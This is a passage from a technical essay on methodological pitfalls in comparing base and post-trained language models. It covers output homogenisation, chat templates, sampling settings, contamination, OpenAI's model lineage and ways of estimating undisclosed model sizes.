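*Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) applies the argument to variety, proposing that a model learns the ideas it produces most often during pretraining and that post-training reveals or strengthens them. The researchers sampled 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended prompts from Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 models and measured how similar the answers' embeddings were. A score of 1 means that all the embeddings point in the same direction.

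| Model | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.790 | 0.822 | 0.831 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.812 | 0.837 | 0.837 |
| Tülu 3.1 8B | 0.706 | 0.802 | 0.807 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 0.732 | 0.819 | 0.815 |

The answers were already very similar after SFT, and the prompts with the most uniform answers were largely the same at every stage. Fortier and colleagues describe the later changes as modest. That is fair for Olmo 3 but less so for Tülu 3, where DPO removed about a third of the remaining distance between answers. The prompts came from a collection known for producing similar answers, so answers to other prompts may be less similar. The comparison also leaves out the base models, so it can't show whether SFT created the similarity or the base models already had it.

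Researchers fine-tuned the Llama 3.1 8B base model on 950 of LIMA's examples plus 30 metaphors in the fixed form "[topic] is a [image]". None of the metaphors was about the five test topics, which were time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope. They then asked the model for 100 metaphors on each topic. One image was clearly the most common for every topic except hope, where the images were more varied. Time was most often a river and nostalgia a photograph. The training data had taught the model only the form, so its tendency to use these images probably came from pretraining.

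Next, they added a single metaphor for each topic to the training data. When the metaphor used the image the model already favoured, that image's average share rose from 39 to 69 per cent. An image that had ranked sixth gained little, reaching between 1 and 12 per cent. The model did not start using implausible food images, such as time as a sandwich, even after 14 passes through the data.

The model started to compare time to a sandwich only when the training data contained five to seven copies of that metaphor, whereas it picked up a plausible image from a single copy.

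In a repeat of the experiment that updated all the model's weights instead of a small add-on, the model never used the food metaphors. But photographs still fell from 79 to 32 per cent of its metaphors for nostalgia, and rivers from 57 to 39 per cent of those for time. A single unusual example may therefore make a model use its favourite metaphor less often without adopting the new one, although the researchers report only one such test per topic.

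### Base models with an assistant's opening

Finally, Fortier and colleagues tested three base models with no fine-tuning. A plain prompt introduced a metaphor about a topic and left the model to finish it. The metaphors varied, comparing time to things as different as a rubber band and a worm. They were much more alike when the prompt began with "Sure! Happy to help.", as a chatbot's reply might. The table shows each base model's most common image with this opening, and the fine-tuned Llama's for comparison.

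| Topic | Llama 3.1 8B base | Olmo 3 7B base | Qwen3 8B base | Llama after metaphor training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | river (87%) | thief (85%) | thief (76%) | river |
| Nostalgia | time machine (30%) | blanket (31%) | ghost (16%) | photograph |
| Doubt | shadow (51%) | shadow (30%) | shadow (37%) | shadow |
| Language | bridge (21%) | bridge (56%) | bridge (43%) | map |
| Hope | light (33%) | candle (29%) | lighthouse (34%) | compass |

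This is the strongest evidence that a base model can be as repetitive as an assistant, but time is an extreme case. For the other four topics, the most common image made up 16 to 56 per cent of the metaphors. Fine-tuning also changed Llama's most common image for three of the five topics. The researchers suggest that a base model has several competing images, and that the prompt or the training data determines which one appears. Results from their other prompts support this. When they put familiar metaphors before the one about time, 82 per cent of the completions compared time to a river, but only 27 per cent did after less conventional examples.

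Another possible explanation is that the chatbot opening led the base models to imitate the output of earlier post-trained models. Web text collected since late 2022 contains a lot of chatbot writing, and a passage that begins "Sure! Happy to help." is especially likely to come from a chatbot. The researchers did not examine the pretraining data in detail, though they suspect that Qwen3 converges more readily because it was trained on more assistant-like text. Testing a base model trained only on older text would help separate the two explanations.

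The study is also small. It covers one kind of writing and five topics. All the fine-tuning used a single base model and about 1,000 examples, whereas developers often use millions.

### Latent habits and the choice of training data

The Olmo 3 study of variety seems to support the opposite conclusion, because SFT reduced variety much more in its Think model, which had only two teachers, than in its Instruct model. Karouzos and colleagues therefore advise developers who value variety to use more teachers, but Fortier and colleagues doubt that more diverse SFT data would directly solve the loss of variety.

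Most of these findings are compatible, because a base model can have a tendency that rarely appears in its output. Suppose its metaphors for time use a river in 87 per cent of assistant-like texts and 10 per cent of other texts. If a plain prompt leads to assistant-like text one time in ten, about 18 per cent of its metaphors for time will use a river. SFT that makes every answer assistant-like would raise this to 87 per cent without teaching the model anything new about time. The teachers' examples could then raise or lower the figure, depending on how often they use the same image.

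The disagreement is over whether SFT can introduce a habit that the base model lacks. The strict claim that it can't is hard to reconcile with the sandwich metaphor, which the model picked up from at most seven copies among roughly 1,000 examples. In a dataset of 2.2 million examples, like the one used for Instruct, a teacher's habit that appeared in one answer in 10,000 would occur 220 times. Nobody knows whether the number of copies or their share of the data matters more, but habits repeated that often could plausibly take hold even if the base model had never favoured them.

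The practical advice also conflicts, and neither study resolves the conflict. Karouzos and colleagues compared models that differed in more than their data, while Fortier and colleagues changed only a few examples at a time. In the Olmo 3 study, models trained on broader data lost variety more slowly, but the finished models were no more varied.

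## Why an identical prompt does not make an equal test

In the metaphor experiment, opening the prompt with a short chatbot greeting made base models' answers much more alike, even though their weights stayed the same. A gap between a base model and its post-trained version can therefore come partly from how researchers run the test. Using the same prompt controls only one condition. The chat template, the sampling settings, the point where an answer ends and the scoring method can also favour one model. Some base models have also already had a little of the training whose effect the comparison is meant to measure.

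### Wording and the chat template

A bare instruction already favours the post-trained model. Adding a chat template increases that advantage because the template's markers are rare in many base models' training data.

Yun and colleagues measured how much the template alone changes what a tuned model writes. They gave five small tuned models the same instructions with and without the template, at temperature 1 and top-p 0.9. In six of the nine tasks, the models answered questions, built sentences or wrote stories, with 512 prompts and ten answers to each. In the other three, they produced 1,024 news items, travel tips or book recommendations, and GPT-4o labelled the topic, place or title.

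The answers were more varied without the template in 41 of the 45 comparisons. On one set of short stories, removing the template doubled the embedding distance between Llama 3 8B's answers, from 0.19 to 0.38. In one example, requests for a random news item produced items about sport, health and politics without the template, but almost only science items with it. The figures for news, travel and books are less reliable than the embedding distances. Yun and colleagues describe them as entropies scaled to a maximum of 1, but many are above 2.

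Halving the variety of stories is roughly as large an effect as SFT had on Olmo 3 in its Instruct lineage, though the comparison is loose because the tasks and embedding models differ. Still, a study that gives the base model plain text and the tuned model a template measures the combined effect of training and template.

The special markers are not the only cause. Replacing them with meaningless ones made the answers only slightly more varied, and plain "user" and "assistant" labels still left them much less varied than a bare instruction did. Asking for creativity inside the template raised the distance between a Llama model's longer stories only from 0.33 to 0.34, while the bare instruction gave 0.48.

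In a second experiment, Yun and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama 3.2 3B base model on Tülu 3's SFT data, once with the template and once without. The maths prompts included five worked examples, while the IFEval prompts included none.

| Model | School maths (%) | IFEval (%) | Distance, longer stories | Distance, short stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 26.2 | 18.0 | not reported | not reported |
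| Tuned and tested with template | 39.4 | 30.9 | 0.425 | 0.365 |
| Tuned with template, tested without | 23.9 | 16.5 | 0.551 | 0.474 |
| Tuned and tested without template | 43.6 | 31.4 | 0.526 | 0.398 |

Without its template, the tuned model did slightly worse than its base on both tests. A researcher who gave both models bare text would conclude that SFT had taught the model nothing about following these instructions. With the template, the same model scored 13 points above the base on IFEval. The last row suggests that performance depends on whether the test format matches the training format, not on the template itself.

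Whether the prompt matches the format the model was trained on also affects variety. The model that had never seen a template showed about 80 per cent of the extra variety that came from removing the template on longer stories, but only about 30 per cent on short ones. Much of the extra variety in the third row may therefore come from taking the model out of the format it knows, which can also make it do the task badly. On 805 general instructions, a reward model scored answers produced with the template higher than those produced without it.

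No format is best for every task. On HumanEval, where the prompt is the beginning of a program, the model tuned with the template solved 30.5 per cent of problems without it and 16.5 per cent with it. The exact figures need some caution, since they come from one small model and it is hard to explain why the IFEval score jumped to 53.4 per cent when the researchers picked a template at random during testing.

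Worked examples are the usual way to help a base model, but they add their own content and style to the prompt. Qiu and colleagues therefore gave their base models two versions of the same three examples, one with lists and bold text and one without formatting. They still treat the base results only as a reference and draw their conclusions from the later checkpoints, which all shared the same set-up.

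### Temperature and top-p

Running both models at the same temperature looks fair, but one temperature can change two models by different amounts. At temperature T, the probability of token i becomes

$$p_i(T) = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

Suppose a base model gives three candidate tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and a tuned model gives them 0.9, 0.07 and 0.03. At temperature 0.6, the base model's probabilities become 0.61, 0.26 and 0.13, and the tuned model's become 0.983, 0.014 and 0.003. The table shows the effective number of tokens.

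| Setting | Base | Tuned | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 2.8 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Temperature 0.6 | 2.5 | 1.1 | 2.3 |
| Temperature 0.6, top-p 0.95 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 2.5 |

The lower temperature removes little of the base model's variety but most of what the tuned model had left. Top-p then removes the rest of the tuned model's variety, because its top token already has a probability above 0.95 and the other two are excluded. These differences multiply over a text. If an answer contained ten independent choices like this one, the base model would have about 620 times as many effective versions as the tuned model at temperature 1, and about 3,800 times as many at 0.6.

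Raising the tuned model's temperature does not easily restore variety. Matching the base model's 2.8 effective tokens would take a temperature of about 4. That does no harm with three sensible candidates, but in a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens it would also make thousands of unsuitable tokens much more likely. Yun and colleagues found that higher temperatures increased variety less with the template than without it.

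Karouzos and colleagues ran every Olmo 3 checkpoint at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95, although the recommended settings for the base model are 1.0 and 0.7. To check whether this mattered, they also ran the base model at its recommended settings. The shared settings made the base model look slightly less varied, with an embedding distance 11 per cent lower on average over the 15 tasks. The distance fell by about a third for one set of programs but rose by a tenth for CNN/DailyMail summaries. Lowering the temperature narrows the choice of tokens while raising top-p widens it, so the 11 per cent difference is the combined effect of both changes.

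That is much smaller than the 62 per cent the Think model lost at SFT, so the choice of settings can't explain the study's main result. But the researchers did not repeat the test on the post-trained checkpoints, which, judging by the worked example, could be more sensitive to the settings.

Comparing models at their recommended sampling settings is useful for choosing a product, but studying the effect of training is better done with the same settings for every model. Even then, a result from a single temperature holds only at that temperature. Temperature 1 with no top-p is the strongest candidate for a reference point because it samples from the model's own probabilities unchanged, but base models often write poorly at that setting, which is why OpenAI ran GPT-3 at 0.7.

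Temperature 0 isn't a neutral setting either. In their Czech tests at that temperature, Milička and colleagues had to exclude some models that repeated one sentence or paragraph indefinitely. Running each model at several temperatures and plotting variety against quality is more informative than using a single setting. If the base model's answers are more varied than the tuned model's at the same quality, the difference doesn't depend on one choice of temperature.

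### Where an answer ends

A base model may answer well and then keep writing, as GPT-3 did after summarising the article about the handbag. A rater who sees the whole output will probably give it a lower score than one who sees only the summary.

Text after the answer can also inflate a measure of variety. Suppose two samples contain the same answer, each followed by a different unrelated passage, and the answer and passage contribute equally to the embedding. The cosine distance between the samples is then 0.5, even though the answers are identical. Real embedding models do not combine text so simply, but the Olmo 3 base model's stories are also about 0.5 apart, so anyone interpreting such a figure needs to know where the stories stopped.

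Karouzos and colleagues argue that length does not explain their results, because answers to school maths problems and answers to questions about misconceptions both average about 140 words, yet the two sets differ widely in variety. But this compares tasks, using lengths averaged over all 13 models, so it can't rule out that one model's answers to the same prompt vary more because they are longer.

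Cutting off the output helps, but the rule for where to cut can create a new bias. OpenAI cut GPT-3's output at the first line break on tests with one-line answers, which suited that model. The same rule would leave only the first line of a chatbot's bulleted list.

The rule for extracting an answer may also matter. Karouzos and colleagues list the base model's accuracy on HumanEval as 1.6 per cent in one table and 18 per cent in another, while the final Instruct model scores 81 per cent in both. The discrepancy may reflect different ways of separating the program from the surrounding text, which would mainly affect the base model because its output is untidy.

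### What judges and measures reward

Qiu and colleagues studied what people notice when they compare two answers. Eight annotators rated the similarity of 90 pairs of chatbot answers, with three ratings per pair. A day later they rated the same pairs again, separately for meaning and for form. Meaning influenced the overall ratings more than form did, but form also had an independent effect.

Embedding similarity had a correlation of 0.42 with the annotators' ratings of meaning, compared with 0.61 for a method that uses the same embedding model but matches the answers sentence by sentence. Its correlation with their ratings of form was 0.14, too small to distinguish from zero in this sample. The ratings of form depended heavily on whether both answers used lists and on how long the answers were, but these features hardly affected the embeddings. The annotators agreed with one another less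 about meaning than about form, which limits how well any measure could match their ratings of meaning.

One pair of answers explained what a linear graph is in mathematics. Their embedding similarity was 0.85, but the annotators gave them an average of 3 out of 5 for similarity of meaning and 1 for form. One answer's definition contradicted its example.

The choice of measure also decides how alike different models seem. For their comparison of 18 recent models, Qiu and colleagues calculated

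$$N = \frac{D_{\text{random}} - D_{\text{inter}}}{D_{\text{random}} - D_{\text{intra}}}$$

N compares the distances between random pairs of answers, between different models' answers to the same prompt, and between one model's own answers to that prompt. It is 1 if another model's answer is as close as a second answer from the same model, and 0 if it is no closer than a random one. With embedding distances of 0.895, 0.176 and 0.101, in that order, N is 0.91. It was 0.34 for overlap in exact wording and 0.10 for the use of stock closing phrases. The models are therefore nearly interchangeable by embedding distance but easy to tell apart by their use of stock closing phrases.

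One measure can show models becoming more alike while another shows them becoming less alike. Between 2024 and 2026, the embedding distance between models from five open families fell by 10 per cent, while the sentence-level distance rose by 9.6 per cent. In the Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 lineages, DPO reduced the embedding distance between the two models' answers from 0.252 to 0.172, but by the end of training the models differed more in their use of headings than they had after SFT.

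Within one model, too, DPO can reduce or increase the variety of working programs, depending on what counts as a difference. Karouzos and colleagues found that, for Olmo 3 Instruct's correct HumanEval programs, the embedding distance fell from 0.109 after SFT to 0.095 after DPO, while a measure of how much the programs' structures differed rose from 0.591 to 0.674.

Preparing the text differently can change a measure's result. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) compares the feedback that people and six models gave on essays. The models' comments were 27 to 50 per cent more similar to one another than the human comments were, and 48 to 59 per cent more similar after the researchers masked superficial variation. Counts of each kind of comment are easier to interpret. Corrections made up 25 per cent of the human comments and 56 per cent of the models'.

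AI judges may also be biased towards text like their own. GPT-4.1 mini judged the Olmo 3 stories, and GPT-4.1 supplied some of the Instruct model's SFT examples. Such bias can't explain much here, because the Think model learned from other companies' models and its stories beat the base model's exactly as often as the Instruct model's did, 97.3 per cent of the time. Only a test with human readers could show whether people prefer the same stories.

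### What a base model has already seen

Comparisons usually treat the base model as a starting point that has learned only from ordinary text. That is a reasonable description of GPT-3, which came before chatbot answers became common on the web. Milička and colleagues describe davinci-002, OpenAI's later base model, as relatively free of other models' output. They say nobody can rule out such output in the training data of newer base models such as Llama and Mistral, which is a reason for caution but doesn't show that any particular model was trained on it.

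In one documented case, Alibaba pretrained Qwen2.5-Math partly on question-and-answer pairs. Comparing such a base model with its tuned version measures only the effect of additional instruction training.

Models may also learn some of what SFT once taught during mid-training, the late stage of pretraining that greatly improved the larger OLMo 2 models' how-to instructions. Olmo 3's base model was mid-trained on 100 billion tokens, after about 6 trillion tokens of general text. The 7B version scored 58 per cent on IFEval by the more lenient count, compared with 18 per cent for the Llama 3.2 3B base model. Olmo is larger and the prompts may have differed, but base models are clearly not a standard starting point. Because Olmo's data are public, a researcher can search them for chat-style text before running a comparison.

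Training data that resembles the test questions causes a separate problem. Lambert describes experiments in which reinforcement learning improved models' benchmark scores even though the rewards were random. Random rewards carry no information about which answers are right, so he takes such gains as a sign of certain kinds of contamination in the base model. He calls this a substantial confounding factor in early RLVR work on the Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 base models. Researchers can check for contamination by changing the questions slightly and seeing whether the scores drop.

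Contamination can also favour the post-trained model. Karouzos and colleagues searched Olmo 3's post-training data for sequences of 13 tokens that also appear in their tests. In the Instruct SFT data, they found matches covering 30 per cent of HumanEval's text and 26 per cent of WildBench's. Overlap was negligible for the summary and story tasks, which makes them better for comparing training stages. Output variety followed similar patterns on the tests with and without overlap.

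### A compact test design

A better test takes every checkpoint of one lineage and gives each of them the same instructions in three formats. Each combination answers a different question:

| Prompt format | Base checkpoint | SFT, DPO and RLVR checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Bare instruction | How often does it attempt the task unaided? | How much of the training shows without the template? |
| Three worked examples, then the instruction | What can it do once the format is clear? | Do the examples help or restrict it? |
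| Chat template | Does it already respond to the markers? | What would a user of the product get? |

Giving the base model a chat template is useful because a sensible reply would suggest that it has seen chat data. The worked examples should come in several sets, so that the style of one set isn't mistaken for the model's own.

Each combination should run at temperatures of, say, 0.3, 0.6 and 1, with top-p switched off. With four checkpoints, three formats, three temperatures, 100 prompts and 16 answers per prompt, the test produces 57,600 answers. Qiu and colleagues analysed more than 150,000 for their 18 models, so the design is feasible for small open models. To see how the models behave in normal use as well, researchers can add one run at each model's recommended settings.

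Comparing checkpoints within a row shows what training changed under that format, and comparing rows for one checkpoint shows what the format changed. If the effect of SFT differs between rows, as it did for the Llama model on IFEval, researchers should report the result for each format rather than an average.

All answers should have the same length limit. The researchers should report how many answers reach the limit and how many never attempt the task, then score the rest both in full and with any trailing text removed. They should measure variety with at least one measure of meaning and one of form, both for all answers and for only the acceptable ones. Human raters who don't know which model wrote each answer can then check a few hundred pairs, rating meaning and form separately.

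## Comparing models of different or undisclosed size and design

Researchers can test every checkpoint of a lineage only if the developer has released them all. Many published comparisons instead compare a small base model with a much larger post-trained one, often from another company. If the larger model writes better, the cause could be its size, its pretraining data, its architecture or its post-training. Researchers can't determine how much each factor contributed from the outputs of a single pair of models.

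### Four models instead of two

Researchers can separate the effects of size and tuning if they have a small and a large base model and a tuned version of each. Zhang and colleagues had annotators rate news summaries from what looks like such a set. These are the average coherence ratings, from 1 to 5, for CNN/DailyMail articles when the prompt contained no examples:

| | 6.7 billion parameters | 175 billion parameters | Effect of size |
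|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1.77 | 2.65 | +0.88 |
| Instruction-tuned | 4.24 | 4.15 | −0.09 |
| *Effect of tuning* | *+2.47* | *+1.50* | |

If the study had included only the small base model and the large tuned one, the tuned model would have led by 2.38 points. There are two equally good ways to divide that lead between tuning and size. Tuning the small model adds 2.47 points, and then enlarging it subtracts 0.09. Enlarging the small base model first adds 0.88 points, and then tuning it adds 1.50. Tuning therefore accounts for either slightly more than the whole lead or 63 per cent of it. Because the effect of tuning depends on size here, nobody can say how much of the lead is due to each.

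Part of this dependence may come from the rating scale. A summary rated above 4 can't gain much on a scale that ends at 5, so two advantages together raise the rating by less than the sum of what each would add alone.

The pattern also changes with the articles. On the BBC stories in the same study, tuning raised the coherence score from 3.16 to 4.27 for the small model and from 2.78 to 4.41 for the large one. This time the larger model gained more, starting from a lower score. On CNN/DailyMail with five examples in the prompt, tuning added only 0.43 points at the small size and 0.18 at the large size. The ratings therefore give no general rule about how the benefit of tuning changes with size.

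The calculation also assumes that each tuned model is the base model above it plus tuning. Zhang and colleagues knew the models only by their product names, so they couldn't confirm this. The small tuned model was a first version and the large one a second version, and OpenAI had changed the base model between the two versions.

### What OpenAI's model names concealed

In late 2022, OpenAI published an index for researchers that explained how its models were related. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models*, used it to draw a family tree:

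| Model | Starting point | Training |
|---|---|---|
| davinci | none | pretraining only (the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3) |
| text-davinci-001 | davinci | FeedME |
| code-davinci-002 | a descendant of GPT-3 | ordinary text and billions of lines of code |
| text-davinci-002 | code-davinci-002 | FeedME |
| text-davinci-003 | "an improvement" on text-davinci-002 | PPO against a reward model |

FeedME, short for "Feedback Made Easy", is a form of SFT that trains models on human-written demonstrations and on model outputs that contractors rated 7 out of 7.

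Ye and colleagues draw a dashed line between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, the generation that begins with code-davinci-002, because OpenAI's documentation doesn't explain how their training differed. An undocumented change of base model, training on a great deal of computer code, and FeedME separate davinci from text-davinci-002, although their names suggest one model before and after tuning.

The proper baseline for text-davinci-002 is its base model, code-davinci-002, and tuning looks less beneficial in that comparison. In one of Ye and colleagues' tests, the models judged whether laptop reviews were positive or negative about a particular feature. With no examples, code-davinci-002 was right about 93 per cent of the time and text-davinci-002 about 86 per cent. With three examples, the figures were 97 and 85 per cent. Across nine kinds of task, text-davinci-002 did better than code-davinci-002 on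 only two, and about as well or worse on the rest. The researchers ran only 100 items per dataset through code-davinci-002, so small gaps are weak evidence of a real difference.

The index also makes the comparisons in the coherence table less reliable. If Zhang and colleagues' second-version model was text-davinci-002, as its name implies, the 1.50-point difference in the large column reflects both tuning and a new base model. The −0.09 difference in the tuned row then reflects a change in model generation as well as size.

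Comparing text-davinci-002 with text-davinci-003 comes closer to isolating the effect of RLHF. But OpenAI warned that models trained by the same method might have learned from different data, so the two may differ in more than the use of PPO. Ye and colleagues found them about equal on most tasks, but their paper is inconsistent about how well the two judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. In one place they rank text-davinci-003 best when the prompt has no examples, and in another they rank it behind text-davinci-002.

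Dropping the prefix from a model's name can cause further confusion. Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?* shortens text-davinci-002 to "davinci-002", which is also the name of a later OpenAI base model that had no instruction training and replaced the original GPT-3 base models.

### A behaviour blamed on RLHF by mistake

The names misled even people who knew the models well. Conjecture's *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), an essay by the pseudonymous researcher janus, compares davinci with text-davinci-002. Its original title ended with the words "due to RLHF", although text-davinci-002 was not trained with RLHF.

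Janus asked text-davinci-002 whether bugs are real. Even at temperature 1, it gave almost the same reply each time, saying there was no one answer, and it often gave the next token a probability above 99 per cent. When janus rewrote part of a reply and let the model continue, it usually returned to the same ending. Asked for a random whole number between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42, whereas text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97. Raising the temperature to 1.4 added little variety, and raising it to 1.9 produced nonsense.

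Several sources then told janus that OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF. Janus added a correction to *Mysteries of mode collapse* and admitted to having discussed the behaviour with dozens of people over several months without anyone questioning the assumption. A separate post, *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, repeated the correction. OpenAI had published a clue in January 2022, in a footnote to its InstructGPT announcement, where it mentioned that the models it offered customers used a "similar but slightly different" training method. The index later identified this method as FeedME.

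Janus's observations about text-davinci-002 still hold, but their cause is again uncertain. It may be the change of base model. In a small test of this in the essay, the prompt imitated a Python session generating random numbers. Text-davinci-002's numbers were more evenly spread than davinci's but less so than code-davinci-002's. Comparing text-davinci-002 with davinci would therefore suggest that tuning made the model more random, while comparing it with its actual base model, code-davinci-002, suggests the opposite.

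RLHF may also have influenced text-davinci-002 indirectly. OpenAI's Jan Leike told one commenter on the update that the outputs contractors rated for FeedME came from a mix of previously trained models, with very few, if any, from base models. Leike did not say how OpenAI had trained those models, but if some had been through RLHF, text-davinci-002 could have picked up their behavior by imitation.

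A later post, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, reports that text-davinci-002 showed more mode collapse than RLHF models did, and that RLHF models sometimes had more varied outputs than base models. A commenter who had worked with samples from the models had the opposite impression, that text-davinci-003 was more repetitive than text-davinci-002, and added that davinci might be an unfair baseline.

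People were still arguing in 2025 about whether OpenAI had misled them. A reply to the post *OpenAI lied about SFT vs RLHF* argues that OpenAI's documentation was easy to misread but contained no explicit lie. Either way, a company's paper about a training method is weak evidence that it used that method on the model it sells.

### Whether tuning helps small models

Tuning can also have opposite effects at different model sizes. Wei and colleagues repeated their instruction-tuning experiment on five sizes of model. Tuning made the models with 68 and 137 billion parameters substantially better at kinds of task kept out of training, but made those with 422 million, 2 billion and 8 billion parameters worse at them. They suggest that learning about 40 training tasks may have used up the small models' capacity, while the large models had enough left to learn how to follow instructions in general.

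OpenAI's contractors preferred answers from the 1.3-billion-parameter version of InstructGPT to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. This seems to conflict with FLAN's result, but the two experiments measured different things. FLAN had to perform unfamiliar kinds of academic task, such as working out whether one sentence follows from another. InstructGPT's test prompts resembled its training prompts, and contractors judged the answers by how much they liked them. A small model can learn to attempt the task a customer asks for without getting better at unfamiliar kinds of reasoning.

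The baselines also differed. In their main comparison, Wei and colleagues gave the base model prompts written for base models. OpenAI gave GPT-3 its customers' requests unchanged, so tuning had more room to improve the outputs. The training data may matter too, since OpenAI's contractors didn't much like the outputs of a GPT-3 tuned on FLAN's data, even though that model had 175 billion parameters.

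Post-training can also help models with fewer than 8 billion parameters, so that size is not a fixed threshold. SFT clearly raised the scores of the 3-billion-parameter Llama that Yun and colleagues tuned, although their tests were probably closer to its training data than FLAN's tests were to FLAN's own. In Chang and colleagues' how-to test, post-training helped every Olmo model except the smallest, which has 1 billion parameters.

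Most of the evidence about individual training stages comes from models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, but people mainly use much larger ones. These results are a good reason to check whether an effect persists in the larger models rather than assume it does.

### Total and active parameters

Even a published parameter count can be ambiguous. A dense model uses every parameter to process every token. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to only a few of many sub-networks, called experts. The total parameters are all those the model stores, and the active parameters are those that process a given token.

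Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, for example, is a mixture-of-experts model with 397 billion total parameters and 17 billion active ones, as its name indicates. It is nearly 15 times as large as Alibaba's dense model, Qwen3.5-27B, by total parameters but more than a third smaller by active parameters, so "the larger model" could mean either.

Whether to match models by total or active parameters depends on what the comparison measures. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested models on about 1,300 factual questions, ranging from easy to extremely obscure. Among 41 mixture-of-experts models, total parameters explained 67 per cent of the variation in scores, compared with 41 per cent for active parameters. A comparison of factual errors that can match only one of the two should therefore match total parameters. Active parameters matter more for speed, because they determine how much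 computation each token requires. Li tested only factual knowledge, so the results don't show which count matters for style or variety.

### Estimating a size that the developer withholds

The most direct way to estimate a model's undisclosed size is to compare its scores with those published for models of known size. OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 gave results for eight sizes, but the company sold the models under names such as Curie and Davinci, without stating their sizes. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, ran the same tests on the models OpenAI sold. On one word-prediction test, Curie and the 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 both had a perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) of 4.00. Davinci scored 2.97, close to the 3.00 of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

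EleutherAI called the match suggestive but not ironclad. It supports the sizes in the base row of the coherence table, but not those in the tuned row, because tuning changes a model's scores. The method works only when the developer has published results for models of known size.

Price and speed offer another clue to a model's size, since a larger model costs more to run. Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* uses them to estimate that GPT-4o has around 200 billion total parameters, and warns that the figure could easily be off by a factor of two. The calculation requires guessing OpenAI's markup. Price also depends on the hardware and the number of requests processed together, neither of which is part of the model.

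*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) estimates a model's size from how well it has memorised famous texts, since larger models can memorise more. Nikolić gave models short fragments from 37 texts, including *Alice in Wonderland* and the Bible, and counted how often they produced the correct next word. In a test on 19 dense models, every estimate was within a factor of two of the true size. For mixture-of-experts models, the method gives only a lower bound, which ranged from 11 to 86 per cent of the true size across the 16 models tested.

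Li's questions about obscure facts use the same principle. His estimates have a 90 per cent range that extends about threefold in each direction. Here are both researchers' figures for three models whose sizes are secret:

| Model | Nikolić, lower bound | Nikolić, estimate if dense | Li, estimate | Li, 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 111 billion | 122 billion | 2.2 trillion | 0.7–6.9 trillion |
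| GPT-5.4 | 111 billion | 163 billion | 1.1 trillion | 0.3–3.4 trillion |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 433 billion | 866 billion | 1.6 trillion | 0.5–5.1 trillion |

Nikolić's lower bounds are compatible with Li's ranges, but the agreement is weak. The two estimates for GPT-4.1 differ by a factor of 18. Nikolić estimates that Claude Opus 4.6 is much larger than GPT-4.1, while Li, who tested Opus with its reasoning mode on, estimates that it is somewhat smaller. Nikolić's figures would be too low if the models are mixtures of experts, but their makers haven't disclosed whether they are.

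These methods have a more basic flaw for studying post-training, because post-training itself changes their size estimates. Li's method put Nvidia's Nemotron-70B at about 490 billion parameters, seven times its real size, an overestimate he attributes to heavy RLHF. His estimates for successive versions of Claude Opus fall from about 1.3 trillion for version 4.6 to 236 billion for version 4.8. The later versions decline to answer more often, and his scoring treats a refusal as a wrong answer, so Li doesn't believe the models shrank.

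Turning on the reasoning mode of DeepSeek V4 Pro raised its score by 17.3 points. A tenfold increase in parameters corresponds to 15.9 points on Li's scale, so this one setting raises the model's estimated size about twelvefold. Controlling for size with such an estimate would also remove some of the effect of post-training.

Signals that don't depend on the text a model produces avoid this problem. In *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026), Ellis, Wang and colleagues estimated models' total parameter counts from response times and the token probabilities reported by some companies' APIs, the interfaces through which customers' software sends prompts. For models with more than 3 billion parameters, the estimates were off by about 53 per cent on average. Companies restricted what their APIs reveal after earlier work of this kind, and may do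 so again.

### Whether two closed models share a base

An exact parameter count would still leave the pretraining data unknown. For comparing training stages, knowing whether two models have the same base is more useful. Li also proposes a test for this, which looks for shared wrong answers about obscure facts. Two unrelated models may both get such a fact wrong, but they will seldom give the same wrong answer.

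GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro gave the same wrong answer to 56 per cent of the obscure questions that both got wrong. For Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the figure was 89 per cent, which fits Anthropic's description of version 4.1 as a post-training update. Between successive versions from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, it was below 10 per cent, about what Li found for models from different companies. If Li is right that these versions came from new training runs, treating GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 as one model with different post-training would repeat the mistake made with davinci.

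The test is only suggestive, because some comparisons rest on as few as seven shared errors. Models that probably have no common base also made matching errors. GPT-5 and xAI's Grok-4 agreed on 38 per cent of their errors.

### What developers disclose in 2026

Companies that keep their weights private reveal little more than they did in 2022. Nikolić writes that they almost always keep even the parameter count secret. Outsiders don't know whether the models he tested from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are dense or mixtures of experts.

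Developers that release a model's weights also reveal its size. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, for example, has about 1 trillion total parameters, and Z.ai's GLM-5 has 744 billion. These developers may still withhold the training data. Policies also vary within a company. Alibaba has released the weights of many Qwen models but not those of Qwen3.6 Max Preview.

Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 allow much stronger comparisons because their training stages are documented and their checkpoints are public. Both also come in more than one size, so researchers can repeat the calculation with four models whose origins they know. In the how-to test by Chang and colleagues, post-training raised Olmo 3's success rate by 5.3 points at 7 billion parameters and by 4.9 at 32 billion. The larger size added 13.4 points before post-training and 13.0 after it. Post-training therefore accounts for 27 to 29 per cent of the 18.3-point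 gap between the small base model and the large post-trained one, depending on whether size or post-training is counted first.

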